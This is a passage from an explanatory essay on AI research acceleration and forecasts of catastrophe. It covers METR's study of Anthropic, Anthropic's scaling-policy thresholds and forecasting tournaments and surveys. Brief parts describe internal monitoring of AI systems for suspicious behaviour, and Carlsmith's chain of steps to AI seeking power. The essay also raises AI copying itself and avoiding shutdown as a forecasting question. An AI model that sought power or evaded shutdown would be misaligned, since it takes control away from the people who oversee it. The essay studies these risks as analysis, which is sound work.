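This would explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since OpenAI's surge had already steepened the earlier trend. METR suggests two other explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. In the second case, tuning could have exaggerated the industry's earlier progress and hidden some of the later acceleration.

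METR and nostalgebraist agree that something other than AI assistance may have started the faster trend, but they disagree about what has kept it going. A steady slope after the break can't settle this, because OpenAI's scores also kept rising steadily after 2024. METR's reasons for its 80% estimate might settle it, but Cotra reports that they were redacted. The public evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic is therefore good, but the evidence that AI caused most of it is largely METR's own judgment. Mowshowitz notes with some surprise that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to give that judgment some weight.

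### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, estimated the researchers' speedup in three steps.

A model's ability depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic staff call gains in this efficiency "compute multipliers". If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from algorithms. If algorithms accounted for a share s of earlier progress, they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times, which corresponds to a share between two-thirds and a half. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty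 about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

Research needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that each can partly replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The pace of discovery is then the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If only labour increases, speeding up discovery 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

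Faster progress uses up easy discoveries sooner, so each new gain takes more work. The number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

A tenfold uplift in this sense is like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, with all thinking, reading, meeting and typing sped up equally. This is different from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

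The first step is reasonably sound. Kaplan says that algorithms have accounted for most of Anthropic's recent progress, which suggests a large s and therefore a figure nearer 2 than 3. The second step is much more sensitive to its assumptions. The table shows the labour uplift needed to double overall progress, before ideas get harder, for different weights of labour in research.

| Share of earlier progress from algorithms | Algorithms must improve | Labour weight ⅔ | Labour weight ½ | Labour weight ⅓ |
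|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.25 times as fast | 3.4-fold | 5.1-fold | 11-fold |
| 67% | 2.5 times as fast | 4.0-fold | 6.3-fold | 16-fold |
| 50% | 3 times as fast | 5.2-fold | 9.0-fold | 27-fold |

Ho and Whitfill's guess that compute makes up two-thirds of the research input corresponds to the last column. The figures also depend on the elasticity of 1. At 0.5, with equal weights at the start, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of discovery, so extra labour alone could not achieve Cotra's first step. If AI did make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, either labour can replace experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic was also running more or better experiments. The check that Anthropic dropped from the study might have shown whether it had moved compute towards experiments. Such a shift would reduce the labour uplift required.

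Squaring also widens METR's uncertainty about the overall pace. With a share of 50% and equal weights, an overall acceleration of 1.3 times requires a labour uplift of 2.6 times, while an acceleration of 3 times requires an uplift of 25 times.

The third step depends on when AI became the main cause. If total research effort used to triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast, effort has to grow almost 16-fold a year. If AI labour supplies the entire difference, an initial uplift of 6.3 has to reach about 14 after three months and 32 after six. On these figures, Cotra's estimate of 10 is too low unless AI became the main cause very recently or ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than the figures imply.

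Cotra finds some support for her own estimate in the Anthropic staff's informal estimate of a 12-fold uplift. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because her method could have produced anything from 3 to 30, and the staff may be reporting something different. In METR's wider survey of technical workers, for instance, the reported gain in the value of work was 1.4-fold to twofold, while the median reported gain in speed was threefold. If Anthropic was right that doubling the pace of progress takes a 40-fold uplift, a 12-fold uplift would be far too small to double it.

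Despite these problems, Cotra is right that the uplift has to exceed the acceleration it causes, unless the other inputs also speed up. This is because labour is only one input to algorithms, and algorithms are only one input to capability. But her figure of 10 is much less certain than METR's figure of 2, from which she derived it.

### Anthropic's threshold and its August report

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, contains two thresholds for automated research. A single model meets the first if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, is not close to meeting this threshold.

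The second threshold concerns the pace of progress across models. To meet it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years of ordinary progress in one year. The policy compares this pace with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

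Cotra interprets the METR study to mean that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. The benchmark scores alone neither confirm this nor rule it out, because twice the earlier rate would be 30 points a year, and METR's central estimate is 29, with an interval of about 22 to 42.

The two comparisons can also give different results. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 14 points a year, scores would have risen by about 18 points a year without it. The actual pace would then be almost twice the earlier pace, but only about 1.6 times the pace Anthropic would have achieved without AI over the same period.

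Anthropic had faced the same borderline case in its August 2026 risk report. It reported in the public version that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

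This criticism is fair. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and the public wording made a close result look clear. Anthropic had also become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in newer models, as Benzinga reports.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main study, agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the early-warning threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Crossing the threshold is compatible with a low risk because the threshold is meant to give warning before AI research becomes dangerous. In May, METR had criticised the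 previous risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

Anthropic then changed its position in a series of filings for investors, which Zinner compares:

- On 26 October it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past. The amended document also stated that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
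- On 10 November it declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and not on observations of current models.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic wrote in its report on Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the expected course of the company's research.

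The policy has a good reason to allow a decision based on expectation. Benchmark scores show how productive research was some months earlier, when the company was developing the model, so waiting for them could delay a safety measure until after the acceleration it was supposed to address. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or by when. METR also could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models.

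Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic mainly to closer supervision of its own work. Its policy describes a state called "eyes on everything", in which the company records critical development activity and uses AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. The company also plans more security research and systematic tests of whether its models pursue the goals their developers intend. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". After the November declaration, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

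### Whether the acceleration will sustain itself

METR's main analysis describes a single change in the rate of progress. If scores rise by 15 points a year and then by 29, progress has accelerated once, but it does not accelerate further while the rate stays at 29. Self-sustaining acceleration would require the rate to keep rising while staff, compute and other outside inputs stayed fixed, but Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout the period.

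Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Finding no obvious bottleneck is weaker evidence than measuring the strength of the feedback, because a bottleneck in experiments, for example, might appear only when AI labour had grown well beyond its present level.

On Cotra's own figures, the feedback may still be too weak to sustain acceleration. Suppose that AI gave Anthropic no uplift in October 2025 and a tenfold uplift a year later, after a gain of 29 points. If labour and experiments are equally important, research effort would have risen 3.2-fold, or about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that self-sustaining acceleration needs at least 15% per point. This comparison again assumes that Anthropic's index and Epoch's have similar scales, and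 an average over the year would hide any recent increase. Still, a tenfold labour uplift and a doubling of progress could both be real without the feedback being strong enough to sustain itself.

If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help would have to keep growing just to hold the pace at 29 points a year. The next year of scores should reveal more than the last about whether AI's contribution is compounding. If it is, the AECI should start to rise by clearly more than 29 points a year without staff or compute growing correspondingly faster. If Anthropic is mainly benefiting from a training method that OpenAI adopted earlier, the rate should stay about the same, or fall as the method's easy gains run out.

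## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the problem of rare events

METR measured an acceleration that had already begun, but forecasts of what AI will do by 2050 or 2100 have to rely on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to collect such judgements systematically. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions about the next year or two. Williams counts 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Other FRI posts reverse the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the question about an AI catastrophe, so Williams must be right.

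FRI's research director describes the tournament's four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. In the third stage FRI merged the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage, and FRI paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

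### What the two groups predicted

The table gives each group's median forecast. For the first question, participants predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. A catastrophe means AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
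|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI | Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| | All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| | AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

About 30 AI experts answered the questions on catastrophe and extinction, but only five answered the one on AGI. Another question asked when a single system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges and meet three other technical criteria. The median answer was 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts, according to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

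Of the published questions, the closest to an economic singularity was whether world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15% in any year before 2100. Superforecasters gave this a 2.75% chance. Five AI experts gave it 25%, but in a survey after the tournament the median of 23 AI experts was 5%. The same survey asked about "transformative AI" by 2070, which it defined as the same jump in output. Superforecasters answered 3.8% and AI experts 15%, compared with 3% and 5% for the period to 2100. These answers contradict each other, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The label "transformative AI" probably made people think of a technology they expected instead of the growth rate in the definition. The answers depend too much on wording for the difference between 3% and 5% to be meaningful.

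### Why four months of debate changed so little

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. On the AGI question, the superforecasters' forecasts moved closer together, while those of the few AI experts moved further apart.

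Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, since nobody would prove them wrong for decades. In support, they report that those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

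The second observation is good evidence of bias, but the first can be explained without bias. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate should make moderate forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. Karger makes a similar point in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

The choice of participants may also explain part of the gap. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Karger adds that three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were not real, so those who took part may have been more worried than other superforecasters.

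### How the near-term forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

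| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, because faster progress in language models would make all four more likely, so the experts' advantage is much smaller. The results still favour the experts' forecasts of the speed of AI progress.

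Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air by more than superforecasters did. In these cases, experts expected faster change than superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate only where technology moved quickly.

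Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups beat a sample of the educated public by a wide margin, but they did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing changes or to extend the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

Accuracy on the tournament's 38 near-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about risk by 2100, so it did not show whose long-term views to trust, as the designers had hoped it would. Correctly predicting a benchmark result reveals little about whether governments will regulate AI well or whether people will keep control of it.

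To find more revealing near-term questions, the Forecasting Research Institute later recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. According to Karger, participants expected the answer to even the best question resolving by 2030 to narrow the initial gap of roughly 25 percentage points by only about one point.

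One promising question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate about tenfold, to 1%. But they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening, so they didn't expect to change their minds.

Evidence about long-range accuracy is scarce. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on changes to borders, so expertise can help over decades on some subjects. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether Bostrom judges that AGI exists. FRI has since recruited expert panels to make new forecasts.

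### Why scores barely separate 1% from 5%

Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 5%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 5%.

| | Says 1% | Says 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Event happens (5% of the time) | 0.99² = 0.9801 | 0.95² = 0.9025 |
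| Event doesn't happen (95% of the time) | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 0.05² = 0.0025 |
| Expected penalty | 0.0491 | 0.0475 |

A forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is 5% understates the danger fivefold, but this adds only 0.0016 to the expected penalty, which is the square of the error, (0.05 − 0.01)². Saying 50% when the true chance is 90% adds 0.16, a hundred times as much.

On a single question, the forecaster who says 1% has a 95% chance of getting the better score. With 20 independent questions of the same kind, there is still a 36% chance that none of the events happens and the worse forecaster wins. The expected difference between their scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 475 questions.

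*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the rule can encourage forecasts of zero. If the true chance is 5%, a forecaster who calls the event impossible has a better expected score than one who says 11%. A logarithmic score prevents this because it penalises the forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the penalty for giving zero to something that happens is infinite. But it would still take about 300 questions to separate 1% from 5% equally well. The main obstacle is that few of the events happen, whichever formula is used.

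Earthquake researchers have a partial solution, because they can divide a region into thousands of cells and score a forecast for each. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends calculating beforehand whether the expected amount of data could distinguish two forecasts. Its simulations used between 2,000 and 20,000 cells, with a true probability of 0.001 per cell. Forecasts of human extinction can't be scored across many cells in this way, because there is only one world and at most one event.

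The superforecasters' own records don't fill this gap. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) analyses one set of data in which 44 superforecasters judged 123 events, of which 23 occurred. That is enough to show skill at telling a 20% chance from a 60% chance, but it provides almost no information about whether they can tell 0.1% from 1%.

For questions that resolve after 2030, FRI therefore rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. The best fifth of superforecasters by this measure gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts, a group of five people, gave it 0.24%. Hadshar suggests that these lower estimates might deserve more weight, but notes that superforecasters did better mainly because they predicted other superforecasters well. Superforecasters are a small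 group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so their scores may reflect knowledge of each other's views more than skill at forecasting AI.

Even the way people express a small probability can change their estimate. FRI asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed them the known odds of some unlikely events, and the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Some people chose the lowest number on the list, so the second answer may be no better than the first. But comparisons can help. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not tried the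 same comparison on experts or superforecasters.

### What small probabilities mean for decisions

Scores can hardly distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 5%, but the difference can determine whether a precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $100 trillion of damage, and a safety measure would reduce its probability by a tenth. If the probability is 1%, the measure prevents an expected loss of $100 billion. If it is 5%, the measure prevents an expected loss of $500 billion. A measure that costs $300 billion is therefore worth buying at 5% but not at 1%.

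This is why the ratio between two small forecasts can matter more than the gap in percentage points. Moving from 50% to 60% raises the expected loss by a fifth, while moving from 0.38% to 3% raises it almost eightfold. For the same reason, someone can think an event improbable and still want to prepare for it. When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did so even though they thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

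Decision-makers usually have to combine several forecasts, and for rare events the averaging method can change the answer more than the evidence does. If five forecasters give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%, the geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of those probabilities.

| Change to the group | Median | Geometric mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.5% | 7.3% |
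| Highest answer is 60% | 1% | 1.7% | 13.3% |
| Lowest answer is 0.0001% | 1% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Lowest answer is zero | 1% | 0% | 7.3% |

The $300 billion measure passes if the decision-maker uses the mean, but fails with either of the others. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct choice, because the expected loss is then the average of the five expected losses. But one person's forecast accounts for 6 of the mean's 7.3 points, so an overconfident pessimist can determine the result. The geometric mean has the opposite weakness, because one forecaster who calls the event impossible reduces it to zero, whatever the others think. Researchers who analysed the 44 superforecasters had a similar problem when they combined forecasts on a logarithmic scale, so they replaced every 0 with 0.001.

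FRI reported medians, which neither kind of outlier can move much. In its follow-up, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, which is a good reason to use it for ordinary questions. For a catastrophe, however, the median discards the disagreement that matters most to the expected loss. It would stay at 1% even if the most worried forecaster were certain the catastrophe would happen. A sensible decision-maker would combine the forecasts in several ways and, if the results conflict, accept that the forecasts can't settle the choice.

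### Base rates and chains of steps

Tournament participants who gave low estimates often noted that earlier predictions of advanced AI, including Kurzweil's, had failed, and that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard because millions of people live in remote places. Such arguments start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar cases. The success of the no-change rule gives this approach some support, since people who predict continuity are usually right.

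Rare events are hard to forecast because similar cases are hard to find. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues can estimate an American's yearly risk of dying in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million by counting past deaths, but they point out that many important risks are unique and have no such record. Where a record exists, the tournament's two groups agreed. Both gave about a 0.004% chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids. This is evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every danger.

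For AI, the estimated risk of extinction depends largely on the comparison chosen. The record of earlier inventions suggests a risk close to zero, while what people have done to less intelligent species suggests a high one. Neither comparison is close enough to show which estimate is right. The no-change rule would also have missed all four of the AI results that surprised the forecasters.

Another argument for low numbers is that a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, and each extra condition lowers the probability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate for 2070 is a well-known example, which Hadshar sets out:

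1. People can build and afford AI systems capable of seeking power (65%).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build (40%).
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great damage (65%).

The product of these probabilities is about 14%, and further steps lower Carlsmith's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe to 5%. Someone who thinks each of the four steps is half as likely gets 0.8% instead of 14%, so a twofold disagreement on each step becomes a sixteenfold disagreement about the product.

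The multiplication is valid only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith's are, but people easily forget this when they build their own chains. Suppose three steps each have a 20% chance, considered alone. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8%. If each step makes the next one 70% likely, the chance is 9.8%.

A fast takeoff could link the steps in this way. Tournament teams argued that it would leave few chances to correct a badly designed system and make it harder for people to stay in control. Regulators could also be too slow to respond. A chain of steps also describes only one route to disaster, and participants listed several, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. The total risk is roughly the sum of the probabilities of each route, at least when they are small.

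Forecasters of an intelligence explosion also have to estimate whether several partly correlated conditions will all hold. For example, AI with better judgement would both automate more research and waste fewer experiments. Forecasters would underestimate the chance of an explosion if they treated the conditions as independent, and overestimate it if they ignored any of them.

FRI's project with 22 participants suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. Both the worried group and the sceptics thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. Over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a broad set of AI-caused disasters, and the sceptics gave 30%. If the sceptics' risk were spread evenly over the millennium, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times their estimate for an existential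 catastrophe in that period. Part of the difference comes from the broader definition, which includes the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. But the sceptics expect the danger to come later and are not relying on the fact that AI has never caused such a disaster, so evidence about the speed of AI progress should matter to them more than their answers about 2030 imply.

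## Researcher surveys and expert panels, 2023 to 2026

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament mainly estimated when advanced AI would arrive and how much harm it might do. Later studies also covered the feedback loop. Three of them produced headline figures between 20% and 23%, but each figure measures something different, and one isn't the probability of an event.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

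In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those it contacted took part. Each person received a random selection of the questions, so only about 300 people answered each question about an intelligence explosion (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

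One question asked about the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. The median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that the argument was broadly correct. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a wide spread of opinion in the 2016 edition, with between 12% and 26% of respondents choosing each of the five possible answers.

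Because this argument uses the word "could", someone who thinks a tenfold speed-up is possible but unlikely might still call it broadly correct. Another question avoided this problem by asking how likely technological progress was to speed up dramatically after machines reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answers were 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty.

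These two medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The release of ChatGPT and its successors seems to have changed researchers' views on when such machines would arrive, but not on what would happen afterwards.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each input. They thought slower falls in the cost of computing would have held back progress the most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least. This counts against an explosion driven by software alone, because if extra researchers matter so little, adding millions of artificial ones would help less than its proponents assume. But suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%, and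 Grace and colleagues think some misunderstood the question.

### Tasks, occupations and a gap of 69 years

AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. It told both groups to consider what was feasible, not what companies would adopt.

| Chance that it is feasible | Every task | Every occupation |
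|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The gap has exceeded sixty years in all three editions of the survey, which makes chance a poor explanation. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Only the tasks question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then name a job that machines would take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have counted physical work only when they thought about occupations.

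A smaller change in the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the others gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates. People who named years put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts gives the two methods equal weight, but nobody knows which is more accurate.

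The choice of method thus changed the forecast by more than the 13-year shift between surveys. That shift is still informative, because even the longer of the two answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. When the wording stays the same, a change in answers between surveys is better evidence than any single date.

### The 2025 pilot study of research acceleration

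METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to define an acceleration precisely enough to forecast. In a pilot study that METR (2025) published in August, eight experts and ten superforecasters considered whether "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would triple the exponential growth rate. For example, if effective compute had been growing tenfold each year, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

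Effective compute reflects both chips and algorithms. The study defined the gain between two models as how many times more computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model with the older one's algorithms. An imaginary panel of experts judges whether two models perform equally well, mainly by their economic value. A company could in principle meet the study's definition of rapid acceleration just by spending far more on chips, but both groups thought that unlikely. They thought the most likely source was improvements made after the main training run.

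The experts gave a threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. The event is less remote than it sounds because the baseline period ended just before April 2024, when Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise 1.9 times as fast. If that index tracks effective compute, a further speed-up of about 1.6 times, sustained for two years, would meet the threefold threshold.

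Participants also said how particular discoveries would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median would rise from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' median, which would rise only from 20% to 20.5%. High scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, would change the forecasts little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

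The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar ratios when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the estimates remained far apart.

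The written explanations show why. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration meant AGI, which they expected to transform energy use. Superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. Evidence that research was accelerating would therefore settle little of this dispute. With only eight experts, one or two people can move the median. All eight also had some experience of forecasting AI, so their answers may differ from those of AI researchers in general.

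### LEAP, the institute's continuing panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a much larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, chosen because policymakers would be likely to consult them. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions.

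LEAP uses the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale to measure AI's overall impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at Level 10. In summer 2025, panellists gave probabilities for AI's level in 2040, and they did so again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times.

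| | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters moved most and nearly caught up with the experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that such repeated surveys may help separate real changes of mind from noise, but also lists framing, anchoring and the selection of respondents as weaknesses of expert surveys. There was plenty of noise here, since 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The experts' combined probability for Levels 9 and 10 hardly changed, rising from 32% to 35%.

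The panel's growth forecasts fall well short of an economic singularity, although Level 9 sounds like one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports on a survey wave that ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. If AI progressed rapidly until 2030, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Growth of 10% would be half of Nordhaus's threshold.

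In spring 2026 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The AGI would have to outperform 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median year is 2050 only if AGI arrives this century, a condition the institute left out when it summarised the forecast as AGI by 2050. The forecast therefore implies about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), rising past 50% several years later.

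### A 23% that was not a probability

LEAP also described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer, so this scenario is the closest of the three to an intelligence explosion. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the question made people choose among three scenarios, because the rapid scenario can be the closest match to reality even if much of it hasn't happened. Another problem is that the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone certain that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and the rest a slower one would answer 23%, while giving the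 rapid scenario no chance of winning a majority. The institute has since corrected its wording.

In a later wave, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, which is a rough substitute for the missing probability. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the conditional estimates, and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the unconditional ones. Both are from the Forecasting Research Institute.

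| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 |
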